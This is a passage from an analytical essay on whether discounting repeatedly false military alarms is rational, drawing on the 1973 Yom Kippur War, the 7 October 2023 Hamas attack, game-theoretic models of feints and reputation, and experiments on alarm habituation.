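Accounts of what the planners wanted Israel to believe support the same conclusion, because they describe deceptions about weakness that would have worked without any false alarms. Ahram Online's *Strategic deception in the October War*, an Egyptian account, says the planners aimed to hide the preparations and convince Israel that the Arabs had no inclination to fight. The Algemeiner's *Golda Meir* (2020) reports that a post-war IDF investigation found Egypt and Syria had fed Israel false information about how much they feared it.

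Edmondson (2020), in *Deception Through Perception*, writes that the exercises were also used to learn where Israel would send its forces in response to a crossing and how long they would take. That purpose conflicts with conditioning, because an attacker who wants to study the defender's response needs the defender to keep responding.

Most Israeli accounts blame "the Concept", the belief that Egypt would not go to war until it could strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria would not go to war without Egypt. Israeli intelligence did not expect Egypt to have the weapons for such strikes before 1975 or 1976. The Israeli research institute INSS quotes Zeira telling the government in April 1973 that Egypt knew it was militarily inferior and was therefore very unlikely to open fire in May. According to the Center for Israel Education's *The Agranat Commission* (2014), the government set up the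 Agranat Commission, a national inquiry, in November 1973. The commission criticised Zeira for holding to the Concept too rigidly.

The timing supports this explanation. Zeira called a crossing nearly impossible in December 1972, months before the spring alarm, so that alarm cannot have given him the idea. Military Intelligence also dismissed the danger of a full war with Syria, where no annual exercise could explain the deployment, and called the Syrian forces' posture defensive.

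American analysts made the same mistake, though the United States had never paid for a needless mobilisation against Egypt. On the day of the attack, a CIA bulletin described Egypt's call-up as more realistic than in any earlier exercise, but still concluded that starting a war made little sense for Sadat. However, the Americans relied heavily on Israeli assessments, so their mistake is weaker evidence against the false-alarm explanation. Ray Cline, the State Department's intelligence chief, complained that "we were brainwashed by the Israelis, who brainwashed themselves".

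It is hard to blame the surprise in 1973 on the Concept alone. According to *The Collapse of the Israeli Intelligence's Conception*, Egypt received Mirage fighters from Libya and Hunters from Iraq in April 1973. These met the Concept's condition about striking inside Israel, and Israeli leaders recognised that they could no longer rule out war. If so, their earlier confidence must have returned by October. The uneventful spring and Egypt's stories of broken equipment may have helped restore it. A false alarm could have done the most damage here, by reviving a belief that the evidence had just undermined.

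The false alarm in May may also have changed whom people listened to. In December 1972 ministers had argued with Zeira, and the head of the Mossad had doubted his estimate. By the autumn of 1973, after he had been right about May, senior commanders questioned his judgment much less. This could happen without anyone growing tired of alarms. A forecaster who always predicts peace will usually be right, so one quiet May was poor evidence that Zeira could recognise a real attack coming. His authority also made his error more harmful than an ordinary wrong opinion, because the leaders heard his estimate on 5 October without learning that most of his senior analysts on Egypt and Syria disagreed.

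Still, the leaders did not simply obey Zeira. Elazar put the army on its highest alert against his advice. The Times of Israel's *Mossad head warned* reports that, according to transcripts from the day before the war, generals recognised that the enemy could attack at very short notice. An account published by The Washington Institute argues that they held off calling up the reserves mainly because they trusted the regular army completely, and less because of the Concept. On this view, they could think war quite possible and still wait, because they expected the regulars to hold the line until the reserves arrived. INSS agrees that Elazar and Dayan underestimated how much the regular army would struggle.

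In the last days before the war, Elazar's deputy, Israel Tal, urged him to call up reserves, according to Jewish Virtual Library's *The Yom Kippur War*. Tal conceded that if he was wrong, they would have spoiled the reservists' holidays and wasted money. His argument shows that officers were considering the consequences of a needless call-up, but not that the expense of the spring call-up decided the matter.

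Comparing the two fronts gives some support to the idea that the exercises dulled Israel's response. The Concept applied to both fronts, but Israel began sending extra tanks to the Golan in late September and had 177 there by noon on 6 October. It took fewer precautions along the Canal, where Egyptian exercises were routine. But Israel had other reasons to worry more about the Golan. The Syrian army was close to the Israeli line with no canal in between, and Syria had just lost twelve aircraft.

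The speed of Israel's response to the final warning in 1973 counts against habituation in the strict sense. Mossad sources had warned of war in November 1972, and Zeira had passed on warnings of an attack in the spring, but no war came either time. When Marwan named a day in October, Israel's leaders still believed him and acted within hours, so they had not stopped reacting to warnings. They had an innocent explanation for the troops along the Canal, but not for a trusted source who said the attack was coming that day.

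The evidence best supports a modest role for false alarms. The exercises gave Israeli analysts a ready explanation for the Egyptian build-up, and the quiet end to the spring alert strengthened the position of the man who believed that explanation most firmly. But without the exercises, Israel would probably have found another explanation, as it did for Syria, and its leaders would still have overrated the regular army. The case for conditioning would be much stronger if fuller minutes from 4 and 5 October showed that ministers or generals refused a call-up because of what the last one had cost.

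### The night before 7 October 2023

Hamas, the Palestinian movement that governed Gaza, attacked southern Israel at 6.29 a.m. on 7 October 2023. Its fighters and others who crossed with them killed about 1,200 people and took 251 hostages. In February 2025 the IDF reported, after its own inquiry, that Israeli intelligence had picked up five warning signs during the night before the attack, and that officers had explained each one by pointing to earlier times when the same thing had happened without an attack following.

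The best-known sign was that Hamas members in Gaza had activated dozens of Israeli SIM cards, which would let their phones work on Israeli networks once they crossed the border. They had done this before without attacking. Senior commanders discussed the signs by telephone in the early hours and asked for more checks, but did not send large reinforcements to the border.

The number of SIM cards is in dispute. In February 2024 Israeli media reported that Hamas had activated about 1,000 at once. The IDF and the Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, denied this and said there had been only dozens. Both had reason to prefer the smaller number because they had failed to prevent the attack, but the later inquiry also put the number in the dozens. The number matters for judging the officers because a few dozen cards could look like another drill, while a thousand would have been very hard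 to explain that way.

Harmless precedents for each sign do not necessarily explain all five appearing together. Suppose each sign appeared on one harmless night in ten. If the signs were unrelated, all five would appear together on only one harmless night in 100,000 (0.1⁵ = 0.00001). But if Hamas produced all five whenever it held an exercise, they might appear together on one harmless night in ten. The officers therefore needed to know whether the whole combination had occurred before, because checking each sign separately could make a very unusual night look ordinary.

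As in 1973, Israeli officers had a reason to prefer the harmless explanation. The army believed that Israel had deterred Hamas and that Hamas's leaders wanted calm and economic relief for Gaza. It had obtained a Hamas plan for a large attack more than a year earlier and judged that the group could not carry it out. At worst, it expected small groups to cross at a few points. The earlier SIM activations were consistent with these beliefs but did not cause them.

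The evidence of intent to deceive is weakest for the SIM cards. Hamas reportedly did not know that Israel could see the activations. If so, it cannot have repeated them to accustom Israel to them. Hamas may have been testing its phones or rehearsing. It may also have prepared an attack and called it off, in which case the earlier activations were less harmless than they seemed.

Hamas's public exercises are a better candidate for deliberate conditioning. From December 2020, Hamas and other armed groups held large joint drills in Gaza and released film of fighters storming mock Israeli positions and taking prisoners. They held another in September 2023, less than a month before the attack. Hamas certainly knew Israel was watching these drills. But its fighters needed the practice and the films were good propaganda, so the drills would have made sense even if Hamas had never thought about their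 effect on Israeli intelligence.

Palestinians also rioted repeatedly at the border fence that summer, which could have accustomed soldiers to crowds and explosions there. Hamas had another motive for allowing the riots, since they put pressure on Israel to ease restrictions on Gaza. The riots stopped shortly before the attack, and Friday 6 October passed quietly, which reassured Israeli commanders. Hamas may have arranged this calm. If so, it relied on something close to the opposite of conditioning, because the commanders relaxed when the trouble they had come to expect on a Friday did not occur.

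## Is it a mistake to discount an alarm that has often been false?

On the night before the Hamas attack of 2023, Israeli officers explained each warning sign by a harmless precedent. They were wrong, but the same reasoning would have been right on most nights, and an army that never learned from precedent would always be on alert. A bad outcome does not prove that the decision behind it was a mistake. Judging the decision requires knowing how burdensome a response would have been, what it could have prevented, and whether the earlier false alarms were a fair guide to the next alarm.

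### When readiness is worth its cost

Suppose it costs a defender c to make ready, and readiness would prevent a loss of L if an attack came. If the probability of attack is p, staying unready costs pL on average, while making ready costs c whether or not the attack comes. The defender should therefore respond when pL is greater than c, which means when

p > c/L.

L is only the part of the damage that readiness prevents. If an attack would do 50 units of damage to an unready defender and 30 to a ready one, L is 20. The cost c includes wages, lost harvests and any risk that mobilising will provoke the other side into striking first.

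With c = 1 and L = 20, the threshold is 5 percent. A defender could respond to twenty alarms, nineteen of them false, and still break even. So the fact that alarms are nearly always false is not by itself a reason to ignore them. In the earlier example of 1,000 troop movements, the warning staff raised 108 alarms, of which 9 were true. Responding to all of them would cost 108 and prevent losses of 180. Responding would still be worthwhile after the neighbour added 36 feints, which would raise the cost to 144.

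By the same arithmetic, a defender can be right to ignore its weakest alarms and respond to the rest. When the staff in that example demanded more evidence, they raised only 18 alarms, of which 6 were true. Responding to those would cost 18 and prevent losses of 120, a net gain of 102, compared with 72 under the looser standard. The looser standard catches three more attacks but raises 90 more alarms, and only one in thirty of those extra alarms is true. That is below the 5 percent threshold, even though 8 percent of all alarms under the looser standard are true. If L were above 30, the extra alarms would be worth answering too.

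### How fast should trust in an alarm fall?

The simplest way to learn from alarms is to count them. Suppose a defender starts with a belief equivalent to having seen one attack in ten alarms. After n more alarms, all false, its estimate of the chance of attack is 1/(10 + n). After ten false alarms the estimate is 1/20, or 5 percent, which no longer exceeds the threshold, so the defender stops preparing.

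More generally, a defender whose starting belief is equivalent to having seen A attacks in N alarms stops responding after AL/c − N more false alarms. The table shows how much this number varies.

| Starting belief | Cost of the measure | Loss it prevents | Threshold | False alarms before the defender stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 attack in 10 alarms | 1 | 20 | 5% | 10 |
| 10 attacks in 100 alarms | 1 | 20 | 5% | 100 |
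| 1 attack in 10 alarms | 1 | 100 | 1% | 90 |
| 1 attack in 10 alarms | 0.1 | 5 | 2% | 40 |

The defenders in the top two rows both begin with an estimate of 10 percent, but one bases its estimate on ten times as much experience, so ten false alarms hardly change it. The bottom row could represent a cheap precaution such as cancelling leave. A defender that reasons this way stops taking expensive precautions long before it stops taking cheap ones.

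A defender may also stop mobilising without changing its estimate of the chance of attack. If repeated call-ups strain the economy until the next one would cost 2 instead of 1, the threshold for mobilising rises to 10 percent. A defender who still put that chance at 10 percent would then have no reason to mobilise.

### Why counting fails when the attacker chooses

Counting works if every alarm has the same unknown chance of being real, whatever happened before. That is roughly true of alarms caused by faulty equipment or flocks of birds, but not of mobilisations, because the neighbour decides which of them to follow through. If it knows that the defender stops responding after ten false alarms, it can stage ten and attack on the eleventh. The defender will then estimate a 5 percent chance that the alarm is real, when the true probability is 100 percent. If each mobilisation costs the neighbour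 m, the campaign is worthwhile whenever the gain from surprise is greater than 11m.

A run of false alarms can even make the next alarm more likely to be real. Suppose a defender thinks there is a 50 percent chance that its neighbour will attack on one of its next ten mobilisations, and considers each equally likely. The chance of an attack on the first is then 5 percent. If nine pass without an attack, the defender should lower its estimate of the chance that the neighbour ever planned one from 50 percent to 9 percent. But any planned attack must now come on the tenth mobilisation, so the chance of an attack on the tenth is also 9 percent, nearly twice what it was on the first.

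A count of false alarms also leaves out the effect of the defender's own response. If the defender made ready all ten times, it has seen only how its neighbour behaves towards a ready opponent. A hostile neighbour that could see the reserves arriving would have gone home each time, just as a peaceful one would. The count would be better evidence if the defender had not responded to some of those mobilisations. In the extreme case, the defender knows that its neighbour will attack whenever it sees no response and stand down whenever it sees one. The defender should then respond every time, even though every alarm will turn out to be false.

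A hostile neighbour may also have stood down because little was at stake. In *The Rational Timing of Surprise*, Axelrod (1979) asks when a government should use a means of surprise, such as a double agent or a sudden change in standard procedure, if using it risks exposing it. A state that has always sent its troops home after an exercise also has such a means, because it can surprise its neighbour by breaking the habit. In Axelrod's model, the best policy is to wait until the stakes pass a certain threshold.

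Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, adapted the model to attacks on computer networks. They describe a means of surprise by two probabilities: its stealth S, the chance that it will still work next year if the attacker uses it now, and its persistence P, the chance that it will still work if the attacker waits. Let f be the share of years in which the stakes reach the attacker's threshold and e the average stakes in those years. Let w be the value today of one unit of gain a year from now. Then the means of surprise is worth

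fe / [1 − wP + fw(P − S)],

and the attacker picks the threshold that makes this largest. Axelrod and Iliev illustrate the choice with a die, so that each year's stakes are equally likely to be any number from 1 to 6, and set w at 0.9. A means of surprise that will probably soon stop working, with a persistence of 0.1 and half that stealth, is best used at once, however low the stakes. If it never decays unless used, and use halves its chance of surviving, the attacker does best to wait for a 4 or higher.

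An attacker exploiting a defender's complacency should be even more patient. Suppose the complacency lasts as long as the attacker keeps standing down and disappears after a single attack, so that P = 1 and S = 0. By the formula, the attacker should then wait for a 5 or a 6. International crises vary more than die rolls, because the largest matter far more than typical ones. If the stakes are 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 with equal probability, the attacker should wait for the 32. If it mobilised every year, it would stand down five times on average before attacking.

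The defender would learn little about the sixth mobilisation from those five stand-downs, because they all came from years when attacking was not worth giving up the surprise. Axelrod warns that leaders may be overconfident about predicting an opponent just when the stakes become large. High stakes also tend to raise L. If a crisis raises it from 20 to 100, the response threshold drops from 5 percent to 1 percent. The defender then needs less evidence to justify responding, at a time when its past experience is least reliable.

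The two sides may see the stakes differently. A summer that seems routine to one government may seem like the last good chance to the other. Axelrod notes that negotiators can sometimes reduce this danger by dividing a treaty, such as a withdrawal agreement, into stages of similar importance, so that no stage is worth cheating on.

### Reputations built up to be spent

Economists have studied the same problem as one of trust. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models someone deciding whether to trust a person whose motives are uncertain and who can show reliability only through actions. That person benefits from building a reputation by being useful and accurate, and in some situations then benefits from exploiting it. British double agents in the Second World War earned their German controllers' trust by sending them a good deal of true but harmless information, and that trust helped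 the agents mislead Germany about the Normandy landings. Similarly, a neighbour that repeatedly mobilises and goes home builds a reputation for holding exercises.

A hostile government can build a reputation for peacefulness only if its neighbour has real doubt about what it wants. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, started from a puzzle about a chain store that faces a new competitor in each of a fixed number of towns in turn. The chain would like to seem tough by starting price wars in the early towns. In the last town, a price war would only lose money, so the chain will give in, and everyone knows it. A price war in the second-last town therefore cannot deter the last competitor, so the chain will give in there too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier town. Kreps and Wilson added a small uncertainty about what the players stood to gain or lose,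 and the chain could then have a reason to build a reputation. Similarly, a hostile government has a reason to behave peacefully as long as its neighbour thinks it might really be peaceful. It loses that reason when it expects no further use for a peaceful reputation.

Suppose a defender thinks there is a 4 percent chance that its neighbour is hostile, and that a hostile neighbour would attack only in a major crisis. Twenty false alarms in minor crises should not change that estimate, because a hostile neighbour and a peaceful one would both have stood down every time. With L at 20, the defender is right not to mobilise in those crises. When a major crisis comes and L rises to 100, the chance of attack is 4 percent but the threshold for mobilising is now 1 percent, so the defender should mobilise. It would be a mistake to treat the absence of attacks in minor crises as evidence about what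 the neighbour will do in a major one.

Rising stakes do not prove bad faith either. Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay (2020), in *Starting small to communicate*, analyse a repeated relationship in which one side does not know how far the other's interests conflict with its own. If the conflict could be large and one party controls the stakes, the stakes grow over time. Someone preparing a betrayal starts small, but so do people who are cautiously learning to trust each other.

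### A game of mobilisation

If the defender cannot rely on the record, it can ask what a neighbour that knows its reasoning would do. A neighbour that has already mobilised can attack or stand down, and the defender can make ready or not. Each chooses without seeing the other's choice. The neighbour gains G if it attacks an unready defender and loses K if it attacks a ready one. The defender's costs are the same as before.

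| | Defender makes ready | Defender does not |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbour attacks | Neighbour loses K, defender loses c | Neighbour gains G, defender loses L |
| Neighbour stands down | Neighbour gets 0, defender loses c | Both get 0 |

Neither side can settle into a habit. If the defender never prepared, the neighbour would attack every time. The defender would then start preparing every time, the neighbour would stop attacking, and the defender would relax again. In the only equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone, both act unpredictably.

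Let a be the share of mobilisations that end in an attack. The defender is willing to vary its response only if readiness and unreadiness cost it the same on average, so c = aL and

a = c/L.

Let r be the probability that the defender makes ready. The neighbour is willing to vary only if attacking brings it nothing on average, so (1 − r)G = rK and

r = G/(G + K).

With c = 1 and L = 20, one mobilisation in twenty ends in an attack. Suppose also that the neighbour gains 10 from a surprise attack and loses 30 from a failed one. The defender then prepares for one mobilisation in four, so three attacks in four surprise it. An investigator reviewing these attacks would find that they typically followed long runs of false alarms and that most caught the defender unready. The defender made no error of reasoning and never became less responsive, but the pattern would look like a cry-wolf effect.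 The record of surprises alone therefore cannot show that discounting was a mistake.

The attack share depends only on the defender's costs, and the readiness rate depends only on the neighbour's. If repeated call-ups double c, the defender makes ready as often as before, but the neighbour follows through on one mobilisation in ten instead of one in twenty. If a surprise attack becomes more valuable to the neighbour, the defender makes ready more often and the attack share stays the same. This is counterintuitive, but it follows from the equilibrium, in which each side chooses its mix so that the other cannot gain by favouring either action.

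In the solution, the defender's response does not depend on past alarms, so the defender is as likely to prepare for the fortieth mobilisation as for the first. Long runs of false alarms are normal. If 5 percent of mobilisations lead to an attack, there is a 36 percent chance that twenty in a row will all be false.

Governments do not decide at random whether to call up the reserves, but their choice may still be unpredictable to an outsider who does not know which minister will be in the room or how the last budget argument ended. A stronger objection is that both sides must know c, L, G and K. In 1973 Israel misjudged what Egypt thought it could gain from a limited war (G), and the calculation would not have corrected that mistake.

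The defender does better if it has a warning sign that the attacker cannot control. *Game-Theoretic Analysis of Cyber Deception* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2019) describes a model in which a sender transmits a message that may be false, and an imperfect detector sometimes flags the lie. The receiver has to interpret both the message and the flag by considering what a self-interested sender would do. In the mobilisation game, the message is "this is an exercise". The defender learns nothing from this message alone, because a hostile neighbour and a peaceful one would both send it.

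Suppose the detector flags 80 percent of the lies and 10 percent of the true statements. In equilibrium, the defender makes ready after some of the flags and never without one. The share of mobilisations that end in an attack falls from 5 percent to about 0.65 percent, or one in 153, and the defender's average loss per mobilisation falls from 1 to 0.13. But only one flag in twenty is followed by an attack, the same rate as for mobilisations before. Attacks are rarer but the alarm is no more reliable, because the neighbour attacks just often enough to leave the defender in doubt. A defender who judged the detector by its false alarms would wrongly think it useless.

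This benefit depends on neither side controlling the detector. The neighbour might learn what sets it off and do the same thing during harmless exercises. If the detector flagged exercises as often as attacks, the share of flagged events that are attacks would return to 5 percent.

### What does a feint earn?

So far mobilising has been free. Suppose instead that it costs the neighbour m. Against a defender who plays the equilibrium, a feint then loses m and gains nothing, because the defender will be no less ready next time. The neighbour would therefore mobilise only when it meant to attack. But then the defender would respond to every mobilisation and every attack would fail, so the neighbour never mobilises unless it has some other reason to.

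Feints against such a defender are therefore worthwhile only if they bring the neighbour some other benefit, such as training its troops, extracting concessions or making the defender spend money. If training alone is worth more than m, the neighbour will hold exercises anyway, and occasionally turning one into an attack requires nothing extra. This fits the Egyptian exercises before 1973, which began years before the plan they later concealed.

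The other two returns conflict with conditioning. Suppose the neighbour gains one unit for every unit the defender spends. If the defender prepares for a quarter of the mobilisations, at a cost of 1 each time, a feint gains the neighbour 0.25 on average and is worthwhile on this basis only if m is below 0.25. The more the neighbour lulled the defender, the less it would gain this way. Gao Jiong told the Sui emperor that his plan would both keep farmers from the harvest and make the guards lax, but once the guards stopped responding, the farmers could return to the fields.

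Coercion involves a similar conflict. Slantchev (2009), in *Feigning Weakness*, points out that a strong state wants to look strong while bargaining, to get a better deal, but wants its opponent to think it weak if war breaks out. A mobilisation has to look serious to win concessions but routine to lull the defender.

Armies nevertheless feint often, and many of their feints mislead the defender about where an attack will come, which can help the attacker at once. *Feints* (Hendricks and McAfee, 2006) models an attacker who divides its resources between two targets while the defender sees only an imperfect signal of which is getting more. Before and during the Normandy landings, the Allies pretended that the main attack would come at Calais, and they dropped twice as many bombs there as on Normandy. Nineteen German divisions stayed near Calais after the landings, so the deception helped the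 attack already under way. A false alarm about timing can help the attacker only later, if the defender still remembers it.

In this model, how the attacker feints depends on how much the defender can see. If the defender's signal is poor, the attacker always puts most of its resources into the real attack and some into a feint. If the signal is good, small feints do not fool the defender, so the attacker often does not feint at all. When it does, it puts more than half its resources into the feint.

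Even so, Hendricks and McAfee find that the defender should not ignore the signal. If it did, the attacker would stop wasting resources on misdirection, and the signal would become accurate. In equilibrium the defender leans towards the target the signal indicates, knowing that the signal will sometimes be wrong. The argument depends on feints using up substantial resources. When sending messages uses no resources and one side's gain is the other's loss, earlier work they cite shows that the messages carry no information. A defender can therefore discount an enemy's speeches much more heavily than its army's movements.

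Feints can also benefit an attacker if some defenders learn by counting past false alarms. *Lying for Strategic Advantage* adds players of limited rationality to a game in which players can misrepresent their intentions. In some versions, the fully rational players exploit the less rational ones but are not fooled themselves. In others, the rational players randomise, which protects everyone, including the less rational, from exploitation. So a defender that reasons well may still face feints, because the attacker hopes the defender learns by counting.

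### Sound judgment or bias?

The case for discounting is strongest when nobody caused the false alarms on purpose. If they came from birds, faulty radios or nervous sentries, and those causes have not changed, the past rate of false alarms is the best available guide to whether the next one is real, and ignoring it would be a bias. A state that answers every alarm may also have no resources left for the real one. Trusting nobody would not solve this problem. Axelrod quotes the sociologist Erving Goffman's suggestion that nothing ought to be trusted once the stakes are high enough, and replies that something has to be trusted even then.

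Discounting is harder to justify the more control the neighbour has over the record, because the neighbour can then use the counting rule to time its attack. Even with a peaceful-looking neighbour, a defender may go wrong if it applies an estimate from minor crises to a major one, or if it forgets that the neighbour stood down each time when facing a ready army.

No single rule does well against every kind of neighbour. Over 100 mobilisations by a neighbour that only ever exercises, a defender that always makes ready loses 100. A defender that starts with an estimate of one attack in ten mobilisations, and updates it by counting false alarms, loses 10 and then stops responding. If the neighbour instead attacks on the eleventh mobilisation, the defender that always makes ready loses 11, while the one that counts loses 30, with 10 from its earlier responses and 20 from the attack. Which rule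 is better depends on how likely each kind of neighbour is. Counting loses 90 less against the peaceful neighbour and, if the war ends the sequence, 19 more against the hostile one, so it is the better rule unless the chance of a hostile neighbour is above about 83 percent. With L at 200 instead of 20, the counting defender would keep responding until it had seen 190 false alarms, so it would be ready for an attack on the eleventh mobilisation.

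That calculation favours counting because it assumes a long peaceful future in which to save money, and a neighbour that attacks on a date fixed in advance. A neighbour that watched the defender and waited for its guard to drop could also defeat a slower learner, but it would need more feints, and their expense would be the defender's protection.

A defender's behaviour after several false alarms can help show whether it is reasoning or has merely become used to the alarm. If it is reasoning, it should drop costly measures before cheap ones, respond more readily when the stakes rise, and react at once to a new kind of evidence. A defender that has become used to the alarm would relax all its precautions together. On 5 October 1973, Israel went on high alert but did not call up its reserves, which looks more like reasoning, though a government tired of costly call-ups might have done the same.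 Experiments can separate these explanations better, because an experimenter can set the true rate of attacks and the cost of responding, and then check whether people respond less than they should given both.

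## How far do people stop responding to repeated false alarms?

People respond less to alarms that have often been false, but how much less varies widely. In one laboratory experiment, some students had alarms that were false at least half the time, and nearly half of those students ignored more than 90 percent of their alarms. But air traffic controllers whose alerts were false 45 percent of the time showed no sign of neglecting the true ones. The difference seems to depend largely on whether people can check an alarm for themselves and how much other work they have.

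### Threats of an electric shock

In *Cry Wolf* (1984), the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz reported a series of experiments in which he threatened people with a strong electric shock. They had not felt the shock beforehand, but they knew when it was due and could watch a clock. While they waited, he recorded their heart rate and skin conductance, which rises with sweating. He then cancelled the shock and later threatened them again. They showed less fear the second time.

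Breznitz called this the false alarm effect. It was stronger when the cancelled shock had seemed likely, and when the new threat closely resembled the old one. Explaining why he had cancelled the shock did not restore his credibility. If the same holds outside the laboratory, an attacker gains more from a convincing mobilisation with no attack than from an obvious bluff, because a defender who believed the first threat loses more trust in later ones.

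Fear is only part of a response, since a reservist who reports for duty is just as useful if he is calm. In some of the experiments, people could protect themselves at any time during three minutes of successive warnings, and most of those who did acted as soon as the first warning began. Breznitz suspected that the timing of this decision explained how fear and protective action were connected, so in the next experiment his instructions put people under time pressure.

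The drop in fear is not clear evidence of habituation. After even one cancelled shock, a participant may reasonably conclude that the experimenter doesn't really give shocks.

### What habituation looks like

Habituation depends on the timing and form of a stimulus as well as on how often the stimulus has proved harmless. *Habituation as optimal filtering* (Gershman, 2024) lists ten properties of habituation, some of which appear even in organisms without a brain. The *Mimosa* plant, for example, folds its leaflets when touched but reopens them if the touching continues. Folding interferes with photosynthesis, so a plant that folded at every raindrop would photosynthesise much less.

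A habituated response comes back, at least partly, after a pause. It usually fades faster when the stimulus is frequent, but it also recovers faster. An attacker who relies on habituation therefore has to repeat the threat often and strike soon after the last repetition. The German jamming of British radar in 1942 may have met both conditions. Egypt's exercises before the 1973 war came about twice a year, which left Israeli lookouts months to recover. Habituation is therefore a more plausible explanation for the British radar operators than for the Israelis. A patient attacker can still benefit from repeating the threat, because the response fades faster in each new series of repetitions. Continuing after the response has disappeared can also delay its return.

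The response also revives when the stimulus changes. On the day of the Channel breakout, the British began to take the jamming seriously when it became continuous. We would expect this of habituated operators, but operators who were reasoning carefully would also have noticed the change. Dishabituation, in which a strong, unrelated stimulus restores the response to the familiar one, is a better test of whether habituation is the cause. If a fire drill made sentries jump again at a siren they had been sleeping through, habituation would probably explain why they had stopped responding, since a fire drill gives them no information about the enemy. The news on 4 October 1973 that Soviet families were leaving Egypt and Syria doesn't provide such a test, because it gave Israel's leaders a good reason to change their minds.

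Weak stimuli lose their effect fastest, and very strong ones may lose none. Gershman explains this with a model in which an organism estimates the strength of whatever is causing a signal and reacts according to the probability that it exceeds a danger threshold:

response = Φ((x̂ − ψ) / σ),

where x̂ is the estimate, ψ the threshold, σ the uncertainty of the estimate and Φ the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose the estimate stays at 0 and the threshold is 1. With an uncertainty of 1, the response is 16 percent. If repetition halves the uncertainty, the response falls to 2 percent, although the organism thinks the signal no weaker than before. It has only become surer that the signal is harmless.

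If the estimate is 1.5, which is above the threshold, the same gain in certainty raises the response from 69 to 84 percent. Biologists call this increase sensitisation. An attacker whose rehearsals look too much like war may therefore make the defender more alert each time.

In this model, habituation and a reasoned change of belief can produce the same behaviour, because the organism is in effect doing statistics without knowing it. Like a count of false alarms, the model assumes that the danger does not react to the defender, just as rain falls whether or not a plant's leaves are open.

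People can habituate to a threat signal and still distinguish it from a safe one. In *Verbal instructions override the meaning of facial expressions*, researchers told people which expressions signalled a threat and then reversed the meanings. The startle reflex was weaker in the second round, but it was still stronger for the threatening cue than for the safe one.

### Matching the response to the record

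Breznitz measured how people reacted to a threat they could not escape. Other researchers have studied people who must decide whether to act on an alarm while busy with something else. In his dissertation, *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon*, Bliss (1993) gave 138 students computer tasks and interrupted them with alarms, of which 25, 50 or 75 percent were true. About 90 percent of the students matched their response rate to the share of true alarms, answering about a quarter of the alarms when a quarter were true. The rest answered nearly all or nearly none. More urgent alarms and harder tasks changed response rates modestly. Bliss later published these results with Gilson and Deaton.

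Matching looks like a sensible compromise, but it wastes information. Suppose three alarms in four are true, nothing distinguishes them from the false ones, and both kinds of error are equally bad. Someone who answers every alarm is right 75 percent of the time. Someone who answers three in four at random is right only when they answer a true alarm or ignore a false one, which happens in

0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 62.5 percent

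of cases. The same arithmetic applies when one alarm in four is true, except that the best policy is then to ignore them all.

People do not always respond in proportion to how often alarms are true. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, describe an earlier experiment by Getty and colleagues in which people responded promptly when at least 39 percent of alarms were true, but clearly more slowly when only 25 percent were. This looks more like a threshold than a gradual slowdown.

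Manzey and colleagues then ran four experiments of their own with 256 students. The students worked in a simulated chemical plant, where they ordered supplies by doing sums and also watched containers pass a quality check. A red light flagged a container as probably faulty, and the students could send it back or let it through. The detector caught 80 percent of faulty containers and wrongly flagged 40 percent of good ones. The researchers changed only how common faults were, from about 5 percent of containers to about 82 percent, which varied the red light's predictive value from 10 to 90 percent.

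In the first experiment, 56 students could not check the light. By the second half, those whose alarms were true 10 percent of the time answered about 16 percent of them, while those whose alarms were true 70 or 90 percent of the time answered almost all. In the less reliable groups, average response rates seemed to match the share of alarms that were true, but individual students varied widely. Of the 35 students whose alarms were true half the time or less, 16 ignored more than nine in ten, another 16 answered some, and three answered nearly all.

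The students who answered only some alarms answered more than matching would predict. They responded to 20 percent when 10 percent were true, 47 percent when 30 percent were true, and 66 percent when half were true. But they gained two points for a correct decision and lost two for a wrong one, so the best policy was to ignore any alarm that was true less than half the time. Ignoring alarms also left more time for the sums.

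This partly answers whether people discount alarms too much. When alarms were mostly false, the students who departed from the best policy responded too often. But points in a game are a poor guide to what people would do if a missed alarm could do twenty times as much harm as a needless response. At that ratio, the best policy would be to respond every time, even to an alarm that was right only 10 percent of the time, and the 16 students who ignored nearly every alarm would be making a serious mistake.

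The apparent stakes seem to matter. Wiczorek and Meyer (2016), in *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications*, had 72 students search blurred pictures with an imperfect detector. They told some students that this was cancer screening with an alarm system, and others that they were sorting two types of tissue with a decision aid. The scoring was the same for both. Of all the groups, students whose detector was prone to false alarms looked again most often when they thought they were screening for cancer, and least often when they thought they were sorting tissue. So a record of false alarms can make people more careful if they think a miss would be terrible. But the framing had no such effect on students with the other two detectors, and the researchers urge caution about the result.

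### Checking and workload

In their second experiment, Manzey and colleagues let 80 students look at the underlying data before deciding. A check always gave the right answer but took about eight seconds, during which the students could not work on their orders. The cry-wolf effect nearly vanished. Even when nine alarms in ten were false, the students checked most of the alarms, and nobody ignored more than 90 percent. They also ignored fewer alarms in the second half of the experiment than in the first, the opposite of what habituation would produce.

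The checking worked, since students whose alarms were true only 10 percent of the time made the right decision on 98 percent of them. But it also reduced the students' output. In the three groups with the least reliable alarms, students completed about a fifth fewer orders than similar groups had in the first experiment. A country that sends out reconnaissance flights at every report of troop movements likewise gains certainty but gets less other work done.

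Doubling the effort of checking an alarm did little to discourage the students. In the third experiment a check took about 14 seconds, and only three of 60 students ignored more than 80 percent of alarms. Giving another 60 students a third task to run at the same time had more effect. The 12 students whose alarms were true 10 percent of the time again ignored most of them, and three of the 12 ignored more than 90 percent. Those whose alarms were true 30 percent of the time still mostly checked.

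An attacker could exploit this by keeping the defender busy. A defender who would check a false alarm that arrives alone may not check one that arrives during a crisis elsewhere. Even unconvincing extra alarms would work if there were enough of them to use up the checkers' time.

The students were also more sensitive to missed faults than to false alarms. In the second experiment, they did not check green lights when 2 percent of those lights hid a fault, but they checked about 40 percent of green lights when 7 percent hid one. A defender that has been surprised once may likewise start to distrust quiet periods, which would make it harder to surprise again.

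### Air traffic controllers

Real operators can differ from students with an hour's practice. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, examined 495 alerts that had warned American controllers of aircraft on conflicting courses. They had expected a cry-wolf effect, because investigators had partly blamed it for some collisions. The share of false alerts ranged from 28 to 58 percent.

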